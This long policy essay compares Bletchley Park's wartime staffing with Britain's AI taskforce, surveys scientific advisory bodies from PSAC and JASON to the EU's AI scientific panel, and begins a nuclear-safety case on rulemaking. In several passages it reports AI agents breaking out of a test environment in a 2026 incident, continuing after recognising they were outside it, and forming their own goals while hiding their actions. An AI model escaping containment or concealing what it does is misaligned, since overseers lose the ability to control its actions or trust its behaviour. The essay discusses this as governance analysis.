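This kind of recruitment was fast and relied on existing trust. The professor knew whether his student was clever and discreet, and the student would hardly have accepted an unexplained job from a stranger. But it missed people. Derek Taunt, a codebreaker who arrived in 1941, thought he might have come sooner if he had gone to a different school and a different Cambridge college. The newspaper crossword competition produced only a few recruits, so it did little to widen the search.

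### From 200 people to almost 9,000

The agency had around 200 staff in September 1939, 1,576 in March 1942 and 8,743 at the end of 1944, then shrank to 5,781 by the end of the war. Grey and Sturdy took most of these figures from the agency's personnel returns, which makes them more reliable than the round numbers in other accounts. *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi* in the London Review of Books, for example, gives about a hundred people in 1939 and about seven thousand at the end of the war.

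Many writers put the total at 10,000, which may be right if it includes people at outlying sites, such as the stations that intercepted German radio messages. The figure for March 1942 is misleadingly low because the sections that worked on diplomatic and commercial messages were moving to London around then. The total before the move may have been about 2,500.

About three-quarters of the staff were women. Perhaps 1,000 people, most of them men, did the high-level work of codebreaking, translation, research and intelligence assessment. Some of the others operated machines such as the bombes, electromechanical devices that tested possible Enigma settings. The rest cooked, drove, typed out messages or kept card indexes, which held several million pieces of information by the end of the war. In July 1944 the agency was housing about 8,000 people, serving more than 30,000 meals a week and employing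 115 drivers.

Nigel de Grey, the deputy head, reviewed all this in 1949 to draw lessons for any future war. He thought the supply of codebreakers had been adequate. He had found it hardest to get mechanics for the bombes, skilled radio operators and clerical supervisors. The Ministry of Labour could order civilians into the lower-grade jobs, but many of those it sent had poor morale and worked badly.

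Managers in Hut 3, which turned decoded army and air force messages into intelligence, mostly let people who did good work do it in their own way. But in the office that ran the Typex cipher machines, managers recorded the output of every shift, machine and operator, as in a factory.

### The letter to Churchill

By June 1941 the codebreakers were deciphering messages from German submarines, which were attacking Britain's supply ships. Winston Churchill visited that September to encourage them. On 21 October four of the leading codebreakers, Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, bypassed the agency's managers and wrote to him directly. Their letter was published as *Letter to Winston Churchill* in a 2004 collection of Turing's work.

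They described three shortages:

| Work held up | Staff they needed | Effect of the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking naval Enigma (Hut 8) | About 20 untrained women clerks at once, and more later | The punched-card section had stopped its night shifts, so the codebreakers found the naval settings at least 12 hours late every day |
| Breaking army and air force Enigma (Hut 6) | About 20 trained typists | Some messages from the Middle East had gone undecoded since May |
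| Testing the bombes' results | Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service (WRNS), promised in July | Staff in both huts had to do the testing as well as their own jobs |

They also warned that the army might soon call up skilled men who worked on the punched-card machines.

The codebreakers had spent months asking for more staff through the normal channels. They explained that because they were a very small section with "numerically trivial requirements", the officials who allocated labour didn't see why a few typists mattered. Secrecy probably made this worse, because hardly any of those officials could know what the typists would be working on.

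Milner-Barry took the letter to 10 Downing Street and gave it to one of Churchill's aides, who was puzzled but promised to deliver it. The next day Churchill wrote to General Ismay, his chief military assistant: "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". He told Ismay to report back when it was done.

Ismay immediately instructed the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty branch responsible for the WRNS. According to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park*, he reported on 18 November that the staff were arriving very rapidly, although some were still to come. Milner-Barry recalled long afterwards that the shortages eased almost from the day he delivered the letter, and that the bombes also came faster. Some colleagues were less pleased, and the four became known as the "wicked uncles".

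In March 1942 Denniston's deputy, Edward Travis, replaced him at Bletchley, and Denniston went to London with the diplomatic section. The four codebreakers' letter had praised Travis twice and hadn't mentioned Denniston. It may have hastened a change that was already likely for other reasons. The museum at Bletchley Park describes Denniston as a reserved man who believed in delegation, had little influence in Whitehall and got on badly with his superior, the head of MI6. By then there were also too many messages for the agency's informal way of working.

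Travis ran the agency with a more elaborate structure of directors, and its workforce doubled during 1942. After the authorities called up Welchman himself, they agreed to exempt from conscription any fit man whom Travis declared essential, provided he didn't abuse the privilege.

### Strict separation and informal groups

At Bletchley, civilians worked beside members of all three armed services, and many people answered to one superior for their work and another for discipline. *Decoding Organization* (Grey, 2012) opens with a memorandum that de Grey wrote in 1943. De Grey thought anyone who proposed such a scheme would be ordered to take "a rest cure in an asylum", but he also pointed out that it had worked.

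Security rules divided the staff further. Most knew only their own section, and many learned the purpose of the whole operation when the story became public in the 1970s. One woman lived with her mother and sister, who also worked there, and the three never discussed their jobs.

According to Lamont (2012), in *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, Grey explains Bletchley Park's ability to function partly by friendship. Many of the senior people had similar backgrounds or had attended the same universities. These ties formed what he calls "micro-networks", which let even the heads of competing sections deal with each other. A codebreaker who needed help from another hut might get it from someone he had known at Cambridge, without either man having to explain his work to a committee. Rank also mattered less than usual. In Hut 6, a major could work for a lieutenant or a younger civilian.

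The informal groups did much less for people outside them. Radio operators at the Sandridge intercept station complained in their union's journal, probably in late 1943, that nobody told them enough about the work. One asked to see a few decoded messages, or to have three or four colleagues visit Bletchley. In January 1944 Sandridge intercepted 35% of its target messages, while Hawklaw station intercepted 64%. Boredom may have contributed to the gap, though the stations' targets may also have differed in difficulty.

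Grey and Sturdy suspect that Bletchley succeeded because of its loose chain of command, while de Grey, in his review, blamed the same arrangements for constant quarrels with the armed services. One example can't settle that disagreement, particularly one with exceptional people and a war to win. Grey also warns that decades of secrecy and national pride have turned Bletchley into something of a myth. The well-documented parts, such as the staff records and the letter, are therefore the best starting point for anyone who wants to copy it.

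### What Britain's AI taskforce meant by the comparison

The British government held its first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the first two progress reports from the taskforce that became AISI don't mention codebreaking. In the first, from September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) calls itself "a start-up inside government". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, praises the taskforce's director for his "General Groves" energy, a reference to Leslie Groves, the American general who ran the project to build the atomic bomb. The report's closest link to Bletchley is its mention that one of the taskforce's advisers won the Turing Award, a computing prize.

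Hogarth describes a shortage similar to the one Denniston faced. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to join. By September the team had a combined 50 years of such experience, and by the end of October it had 150, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report.

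Adding up years of experience is an odd way to measure a team. Fifty people with three years each would score the same as ten people with 15. Hiring an administrator or a security officer would also add nothing to the total, however badly the researchers need one. A headcount is at least easier to check. *AI Safety Institute*, the third report (Hogarth, 2024), gave a headcount and a target of 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year.

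Ministers used Bletchley Park mainly as a symbol of British technology, and none of the statements cited here is about how to recruit or organise experts. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* describes the site as one of the birthplaces of computer science. According to LBC's *‘No better place’ than Bletchley Park to host world’s first AI safety*, Rishi Sunak said there was "no better place" for the summit because of Britain's history of transformative technologies. Wingate (2023) reported in *UK PM Rishi Sunak announces Bletchley Park as site of autumn AI* that James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, traced the origins of modern AI to the site.

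In May 2026 the New York Times report in The Indian Express described AISI's staff in passing as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* says the government used a different model for the 2023 taskforce, the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Bletchley is still worth testing as a model because its records show in detail what happened when a government brought in outside experts quickly.

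### What carries over

Of the wartime codebreakers' practices, mixing disciplines applies best to AI oversight. Generals could not use a decoded message until someone had translated it, and a single message rarely meant much until someone had compared it with thousands of others. Mathematicians could not have done this without linguists and indexers. AI testers also combine disciplines because no single discipline covers all the work.

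Denniston's list would be fairly easy to copy. A government could ask 60 academics in biology, cyber security and machine learning whether they would come at short notice after a serious incident, start their security vetting early and run a one-week course for them every year. But most people with experience of frontier models work for the developers, so a university list would be weaker in machine learning than Denniston's was in mathematics. The government should also advertise for candidates, or it will find only people its advisers already know.

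A modern testing institute also needs support staff, but not in Bletchley's ratio. Bletchley had roughly nine other staff for each person in high-level work, while AISI has about one non-technical employee for each technical one. Copying the wartime ratio would make no sense, since software now does much of what typists and clerks did, and AISI doesn't have to house its staff or bus them to work. The four codebreakers looked at where work was piling up and worked out that they needed 20 clerks. A testing institute can use its own backlog in the same way to identify which staff it lacks.

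The four Bletchley codebreakers never mentioned money. They needed workers whom other organisations also wanted, and Churchill gave them priority. By contrast, the 2023 taskforce had £100m from the start, as Computer Weekly reported, but remained subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of its department. The vaccine team is a better precedent than Bletchley for fast funding, because it had a protected budget and faster approval from ministers. British Progress wants the government's newer AI taskforce to have power over other departments as well, which would be closer to what Churchill's order did.

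Direct access to the prime minister helped the codebreakers in 1941 because Churchill already valued their work and could fix the problem with one instruction. When AISI wrote to the prime minister in November 2026, it was warning him about a danger that no single order could remove. Access is therefore most useful for practical obstacles, such as a delayed security clearance or a department that won't lend a specialist. A new body could allow its director to send a request to the head of government's office if it is holding up a test and has gone unanswered for 30 days. By the time the codebreakers wrote to Churchill, they had already lost more than five months of some Middle East messages.

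### What doesn't carry over

Wartime recruiters had advantages that no AI institute has. Young men who turned Bletchley down could expect conscription, and many who accepted believed they were helping to save the country. AI specialists can take far better-paid jobs outside government. Hogarth's second report says the taskforce "can't compete on compensation" but can compete on mission. Mission will attract some people, but few will feel about it as they would about a war. Bletchley's successor soon faced the question of pay too. *Recruitment in 1945 and ‘Peculiar Personal Characteristics’* (Schaefer, 2024) reports that in late 1945 senior officials were already corresponding about its size, structure and salaries.

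Unlike AISI, the codebreakers were also working against an enemy. They intercepted its messages without its cooperation and had to hide their success, because the Germans would have changed the system if they had known. AISI gets its models from the companies, several of which promised the taskforce early access in June 2023, and it tells them about the weaknesses it finds. It also faces a risk that Bletchley did not, that staff will be lenient towards a company they hope to work for.

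The codebreakers could also tell quickly when they were right, because a correct Enigma setting turned gibberish into German. AI testers get a similarly clear sign only when they break a model's safeguards. If the model keeps refusing, it may be safe, or the testers may have tried the wrong approach.

Even at Bletchley, it was hard to measure what the decrypted messages were worth. Hinsley suggested that the work may have shortened the war by two to four years, but he stressed how doubtful such estimates are. An AI institute has the same difficulty when ministers ask how many disasters it has prevented, so it is better off reporting the weaknesses it found and whether developers fixed them.

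Secrecy is the part of wartime codebreaking that could do the most harm if a government copied it. A regulator that keeps an AI model off the market has to give its reasons, whereas the codebreakers didn't have to justify their decisions to the public. Their staff kept quiet for about 30 years after the war. Secrecy also hid Bletchley's mistakes from people who might have learned from them. In the summer of 1941, for example, the naval section needed 20 clerks, and almost nobody outside Bletchley could have pointed this out.

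Some separation still makes sense inside a testing body. A specialist in viruses doesn't need to see a developer's security plans, and fewer people can leak a dangerous method if fewer know it. But staff who never hear what their work led to will lose interest, as the operators at Sandridge did, and unlike wartime conscripts they can resign. A monthly briefing with the sensitive details removed would take each person about an hour.

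## Setting up independent scientific advice

Bletchley Park had almost no outside critics because its work was secret. A body that tests AI models can recruit them, usually by forming a committee of scientists who work elsewhere and meet a few times a year.

These advisers differ from expert employees mainly in whom they answer to. Suppose a virologist at a testing institute thinks one of its biology tests is worthless. She can tell her director, but if he disagrees, she normally has to run the test anyway. A virologist on an advisory committee can tell the minister in a published letter and then go back to her university. She is outside the chain of command, so she risks little by contradicting it. But she also knows less about the institute's work, which she may see on only 20 days a year, and the staff may have changed the test by the time her committee agrees on a letter.

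A government that wants this kind of advice has seven main choices to make:

- Who appoints the members. Ministers can pick people who already agree with them, while a committee that picks its own members may keep choosing people like itself.
- Who sets the questions. If only officials can set them, the committee can't look into a mistake that officials would prefer to ignore.
- What secret material the members see. Without the raw test results, they can only comment on the institute's summary of them.
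- Whether the committee has its own staff. Members with other jobs depend heavily on whoever drafts their papers.
- Whether it publishes its advice. Ministers may listen more readily to private advice, but they can also bury it.
- What interests members may have. A rule against anyone who has ever taken a developer's money would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.
- Whether the government has to reply.

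### Four American advisory bodies

The United States has tried several combinations of these choices, and four of its advisory bodies lasted long enough to show how some of those combinations worked.

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It had about 18 part-time members, mostly university scientists, and its chair was normally also the president's science adviser. The members saw secret material and met the president. Although the armed forces wanted to run space exploration, the committee helped persuade Eisenhower in early 1958 to put it under a civilian agency, which became NASA.

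The committee lost favour when its members opposed projects that presidents wanted. In 1969 several former members argued publicly against President Nixon's missile defence system. Richard Garwin, a serving member, then led a White House review of a planned supersonic airliner. The review was critical, and the administration kept it secret. Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner anyway, without using the report, and Congress stopped funding the project in 1971. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, officially to streamline the White House, but he had also come to see the scientists as disloyal. The committee had no legal protection and no rule on whether members could publicly disagree with the president.

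Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of scientific advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it, and congressional committees requested most of its studies. By the time it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22m a year. Its reports usually set out options instead of recommending one, which helped it keep the trust of both parties. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and Congress drew on that work in 1988 when it banned most private employers from using them.

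The office closed in September 1995 because Congress stopped funding it. A new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was easy to cut. Critics complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies could do the same work. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Closing it saved roughly 1% of Congress's budget. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law but has no money to operate.

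JASON, a group of scientists that has advised the US government on defence since 1960, chooses its own members. It has usually had 30 to 60 members, mostly professors with security clearances, who spend part of each summer working on questions from government agencies. In 1995 it concluded that the United States could keep its existing nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. President Clinton announced soon afterwards that he would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests.

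JASON chooses its own members, and it has twice lost a Pentagon sponsor. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency dropped the group after it refused to admit people the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over. In March 2019 that office did not renew the main contract, saying it wanted technical advice on more economical terms. Within weeks, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, gave JASON a new contract. The group survived because it had other customers, one of which needed it. Choosing its own members also kept JASON dominated by physicists for a long time, much as Bletchley's recruiters kept finding people from the same few colleges.

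The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards owes its legal protection to advice that officials ignored. In 1956 an earlier version of the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld the report and approved construction. Members of Congress were furious when they found out, and in 1957 they put the committee into law. It had to review each application for a large reactor and report on it, and the commission had to publish the report. (The reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, without causing serious harm outside the plant.)

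The law allows the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards up to 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints for four-year terms, and the committee has its own support staff. In 1966 it pressed the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, to take the danger of a core meltdown more seriously, which led to the later dispute over emergency cooling. The regulator doesn't have to follow the committee's advice, but by custom its managers reply in writing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, which only Congress could remove.

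The two bodies that lasted each had protection that was hard to remove in a single decision. JASON had several paying customers, and the reactor committee's report was a compulsory step in licensing. Four well-known cases can't prove much, though. Advisers can also be useful even if their committee doesn't last, as Garwin was when he won the argument over the airliner two years before his committee ended.

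### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel of AI experts resembles the reactor committee most closely, because its powers come from legislation. The European Commission appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. More than 1,000 people applied, a spokesman for a Czech university said in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. The members recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Most work at universities, and companies are represented in a separate Advisory Forum, according to the Commission.

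The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. It can have no more than three nationals of any EU country, and must have at least one from each country with a suitable applicant. Members can't work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they have to publish their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives. The rule doesn't directly cover contracts held by a member's employer. This matters because some of the best AI testers work for non-profits that developers invite to examine their models. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, is on the panel and co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models. The declarations let outsiders see such links, but the AI Office has to decide when they are a problem.

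The panel is less independent of the AI Office. The office and the Commission's research centre supply the panel's secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission picks the members who work on each task, after consulting the chair. It pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requested, so members who investigate something on their own initiative apparently work unpaid.

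On 5 November the European Commission still listed Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, as a panel member. The list may have been out of date. If it was current, someone who advises the office from inside could vote on whether to send it a formal warning. One vote in 60 will rarely matter, but the arrangement would blur the difference between an independent adviser and an employee.

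The panel can also ask for company records. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel (20 people) and has to show that the work is impossible without the records. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the members helping with the task, normally two, see what the company sends. This protects trade secrets, but the other members have to rely partly on trust in those colleagues when they vote.

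The panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it is capable enough to count as having systemic risk. An alert on the second ground can lead to extra duties for a developer that has so far avoided them.

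Suppose a panel member notices that a newly released model keeps breaking out of its test environment. She drafts an alert with the provider's contact details, the facts and her reasons. If 31 of the 60 members approve, the panel sends it through a secure system. The AI Office then has two weeks to start using its powers, such as demanding documents or testing the model, or close the alert. But officials can ask for more information, and the two weeks don't start until they have it. The European Commission's regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for records but, strangely, not when it closes an alert, even though ignoring a warning is the more serious decision.

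Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission did not appoint anyone to the panel until June 2026, so no panel existed to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

### No public alert so far

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had used this power. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, described the panel's work in some detail but mentioned no alert. The panel may have sent one privately. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests", but doesn't make clear whether an alert counts as either.

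The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

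Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* credits the panel with more than this, including requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Mondaq's description, the requests the office sent in August, before the special meeting, covered the same subjects. The Commission's own claim is narrower and better supported.

The panel was probably more useful in this case contributing questions than it would have been sending an alert. The AI Office was already willing to act, and since August it has been able to demand information without waiting for a warning. An alert is more useful when officials are reluctant, because it forces them to decide by a deadline. Still, the questions went out 16 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in. If the panel had sent a complete alert in mid-August, the office would have had to decide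 by the end of that month.

Panel members may have had a legal reason to hesitate. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the law applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, Punto Informatico reports. Companies may challenge that reading in court, and a new panel might not want to base its first alert on it.

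### Other scientific advice on AI

The other main sources of advice have fewer formal powers. Blank areas in the rules are common, so some entries below describe practice.

| Adviser | Who appoints it | Who sets the questions | Whose staff support it | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The AI Office, or the panel itself for alerts | The Commission's | The AI Office must act on an alert or close it |
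| British taskforce's advisory board (2023) | The government | Mainly the taskforce | The taskforce's | No |
| US president's science council | The president | Mainly the president | The executive branch's | No |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's shortlist | Partly the General Assembly | The UN's | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominated an advisory panel | The chair and writers, within an agreed subject | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | No |

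Britain's board had seven members in September 2023. Three were senior national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, and a fourth represented the prime minister at the coming AI summit. Because these four worked for the government or spoke for it, the board was good at getting access within government but less suited to contradicting it. The board seems to have published no advice of its own, so outsiders can't tell what it achieved.

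President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will produce the report on AI's risks that he requested, which is separate from the Super Intelligence Force's. The council is a distant successor to Eisenhower's committee and shares its weakness, because the president chooses its members and can dismiss them. The Associated Press notes that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, now serves on the president's technology advisory council, apparently the same body. His experience is in investing, not testing models. If the report criticised the administration's hands-off policy, that would be quite good evidence that the council is independent. A reassuring report would be harder to interpret, because the council might have written it whatever the evidence.

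The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from all regions and produced its first short brief on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. That is fast for an international body. Its independence is harder to establish. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They say this isn't evidence of capture. They also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, then relies on much the same evidence. It may have had little choice, since outsiders have produced few alternatives, but it could have marked which findings depend on developers' own claims.

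Governments agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated people to comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries for policymakers line by line. Without that step, it is easier to include bad news in the AI report, but also easier for governments to ignore the report because they never agreed to the wording. It makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to respond to it. Its secretariat is in AISI, which makes it easier to find technical staff but creates a potential conflict of interest when the writers assess AISI's research.

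Bengio also sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and was on the British board. He is an obvious choice for each, but a minister who hears the same warning from three of these bodies may mistake it for three independent opinions. The bodies will agree partly because they have read the same papers and invited the same people. A new national committee would add more if most of its members had not served on the others and one or two had publicly disagreed with those bodies.

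### Reporting disagreement

The UN panel's 40 experts come from different countries and disciplines, and they will disagree about AI. The panel acknowledged this in its preliminary report of July 2026 by noting that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues complain that the report otherwise presents a consensus, although the panel's job includes documenting disagreement. Readers can't tell how many members doubted a finding, or why.

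If a committee hides a real dispute, ministers may base a decision on the disputed point without knowing it. Committees play down disagreements because ministers want a clear answer and lobbyists will quote a dissenting member for years. Vote counts can also mislead, because 12 biologists and three programmers might split 12 to three on a question about software. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lets members add signed comments to its letters, so the regulator gets one main answer and can also see who disagreed and why.

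A good account of a disagreement might explain how each view would affect policy, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two lessons from it in the press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). One is that the people running the test neglected basic cyber security. The other, which the panel considers graver, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Both could be true, but a minister who believed only the first would pay for better-isolated test networks, while one who believed the second would also want limits on how companies train their models.

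Suppose a committee of 15 splits over how much weight to give each lesson. It could write:

> All 15 members agree that the test environment was badly isolated and that the agents broke out of it. Ten think the agents' training is the more serious cause, because the agents continued after recognising that they were outside the test. Five think the evidence is too weak to conclude this, because it comes from one company's agents in an unusual test. Repeating the test in a properly isolated network and counting escape attempts, including failed ones, would help settle the disagreement. Until then, all 15 support better isolation, and ten also support a review of training methods.

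The members and their reasons here are invented. The statement gives the minister something she can do immediately without taking sides, and describes a test that might change some members' minds. Better isolation would reduce successful escapes whichever side is right, so counting only those wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If agents in a sealed network kept trying to get out, the five doubters would find their position harder to defend.

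### Specimen terms of reference

The terms below are for a committee that advises a country with a testing institute and a separate regulator. They combine the reactor committee's duty to publish, the EU panel's right to send a warning, and JASON's practice of serving several customers. The EU requires a majority vote for a warning because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. These terms require only a third of the votes because a warning only obliges officials to reply, though the lower threshold will probably produce more false alarms.

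The committee would be cheap. If 15 members each worked 40 days a year at £1,000 a day, they would cost £600,000 a year, or 1% of AISI's average annual budget before the October increase. Six staff might cost about another £600,000.

The committee advises the minister, the regulator and Parliament on the risks of frontier models and on the quality of the institute's tests, but doesn't manage the institute. Its 15 members serve four-year terms, and about a quarter of the places fall vacant each year. The national science academies propose two names for each place, and the minister chooses one. The minister may remove a member only for misconduct, incapacity or hiding an interest. The minister, the regulator or a committee of Parliament may ask the committee a question, but it keeps at least a third of its time for questions of its own. Members hold the security clearance they need, and the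 institute gives them raw results and company records within ten working days of a request, which its agreements with developers allow. The committee hires its own staff and has its own budget line, which Parliament sets for four years. Members hold no shares in frontier developers and take no pay from them. They publish their interests, including their employers' contracts with developers, and stand aside where these could affect their advice. Any five members may send an urgent warning, and the minister and the regulator each reply in writing within 14 days, saying what they will do and why. Asking for more information doesn't extend the deadline. The committee publishes its advice, its warnings and the replies within 30 days. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but tells a committee of Parliament what it has left out. Where members disagree, the committee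 states what they agree on, how many hold each view, their reasons, and what evidence could settle the question, and any member may add a signed comment. Members may also criticise government policy in public under their own names, provided they reveal nothing confidential, and the minister may not remove them for doing so.

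## Turning a technical safety concern into a rule

A committee's warning may oblige a minister to reply, but a developer can ignore it. To change what developers do, the government has to turn the warning into a rule that somebody can break. That takes six steps, and each has a usual way of going wrong:

1. Describe the hazard, event by event, up to the person who gets hurt. Officials often describe it too broadly ("unsafe AI"), or copy the last accident so closely that the next one falls outside the rule.
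2. Choose something to measure. The usual mistake is to pick what is easy to count, such as pages of documentation, instead of something that changes when the danger does.
3. Set a threshold. Regulators are tempted to choose a number that every company already meets. They may also leave out the reason for it, so that nobody can later tell whether it is still right.
4. State the duty, meaning who must do what and by when. Many duties name nobody, or only ask companies to "consider" something.
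5. Say how a company shows that it has complied. A company that can choose its own test will probably choose one it passes.
6. Attach a consequence. If the only penalty is closure, the regulator will hardly ever dare to use it, and a small fine won't change what companies do.

### The doubt about emergency cooling

American regulators went through all six steps in the early 1970s when they made a rule on emergency cooling for nuclear reactors. A reactor's core contains tens of thousands of fuel rods, thin metal tubes (called cladding) filled with uranium pellets. Water flowing between the rods carries their heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the nuclear reaction stops, but the fuel's radioactivity still produces enough heat to melt it. An emergency system therefore has to flood the core again within about a minute.

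In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of an emergency cooling system. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break and pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break, according to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation. The tests didn't prove that a real system would fail, because the model had a core nine inches long instead of 144 and only one cooling loop, which gave the water fewer ways to reach the core. But the computer programs that designers of real systems relied on had not predicted the result.

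Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found a second problem. Very hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle. If it shatters, the core can collapse into a heap that water can't cool. Manufacturers said the cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). The Oak Ridge tests found significant brittleness after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, according to a longer history hosted by the NRC. The danger therefore depended on both how hot the cladding got and how long it stayed hot.

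At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had only a general requirement for "abundant emergency core cooling", adopted in February 1971, according to a later court opinion on Justia. The requirement was too vague to check a design against. The commission was reviewing more than 50 plant applications, and it tried to keep the Idaho results quiet until the Washington Post reported them in May.

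On 19 June, before its task force had finished its report, the commission announced numerical interim criteria, which it formally published ten days later. In the worst credible accident, the hottest cladding could not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C), and no more than 1% of the cladding could react with water or steam. Because of the Idaho tests, manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water pumped in while the reactor was still emptying would be lost.

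Critics suspected that the commission had chosen the numbers in its criteria to suit the industry. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), an account sympathetic to those critics, every reactor that was operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. But the longer history shows that some could do so only by cutting power, by amounts ranging from 2% at two plants to an estimated 7% or 8% at another. The criteria therefore did constrain some plants, and utilities intensely disliked the cuts.

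Relying on a temperature limit was a worse fault, because cladding could stay below 2,300°F and still become brittle if it stayed hot long enough. The criteria required operators to cool the cladding before it became brittle, but gave no number for when that would be. William Cottrell, who ran the safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the commission that his staff doubted the temperature limit would prevent brittleness in all conditions.

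### A public hearing and a final rule

The interim criteria were supposed to reassure the boards that licensed individual plants, but in December 1971 one board said it still didn't know enough to license a reactor at Indian Point, near New York. By then the commission had ordered a single public hearing to avoid repeating the same argument for every plant. The hearing took 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973, and its transcript fills more than 22,000 pages.

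Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) lists the hearing's participants as the commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the commission's main critics. The hearing board consisted of the commission's own employees.

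Many of the commission's experts disagreed with its official position, and their views reached the record in several ways. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) describes them:

- The commission released internal memos that it could legally have kept back.
- The staff put into evidence the views of two colleagues who largely disagreed with the original staff position.
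- Twelve witnesses came from Oak Ridge and from a contractor, Aerojet Nuclear, and some of them at first disagreed with the staff too.
- The staff published early drafts, their consultants' comments and more than 100 pages of notes from their discussions.
- The other participants could question witnesses. The citizens' groups used more than 50 of the first 122 days to do so.

The staff wrote this account partly to answer complaints that the hearing was unfair, so it probably makes them look more generous than they were. The commission had also let the members of its reactor advisory committee answer written questions instead of testifying. The critics knew what to ask for because three of them had visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, found to their surprise that the scientists there mostly shared their doubts, and gone home with a load of the commission's documents. Without that visit, the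 two colleagues' dissent might have remained internal.

The commission announced its final rule in December 1973. Lawyers know it as 10 CFR 50.46, its place in the federal code of regulations.

| What the calculation has to show | Interim criteria (1971) | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest cladding | No more than 2,300°F | No more than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) |
| Cladding turned to oxide | No number | No more than 17% of the wall's thickness at any point |
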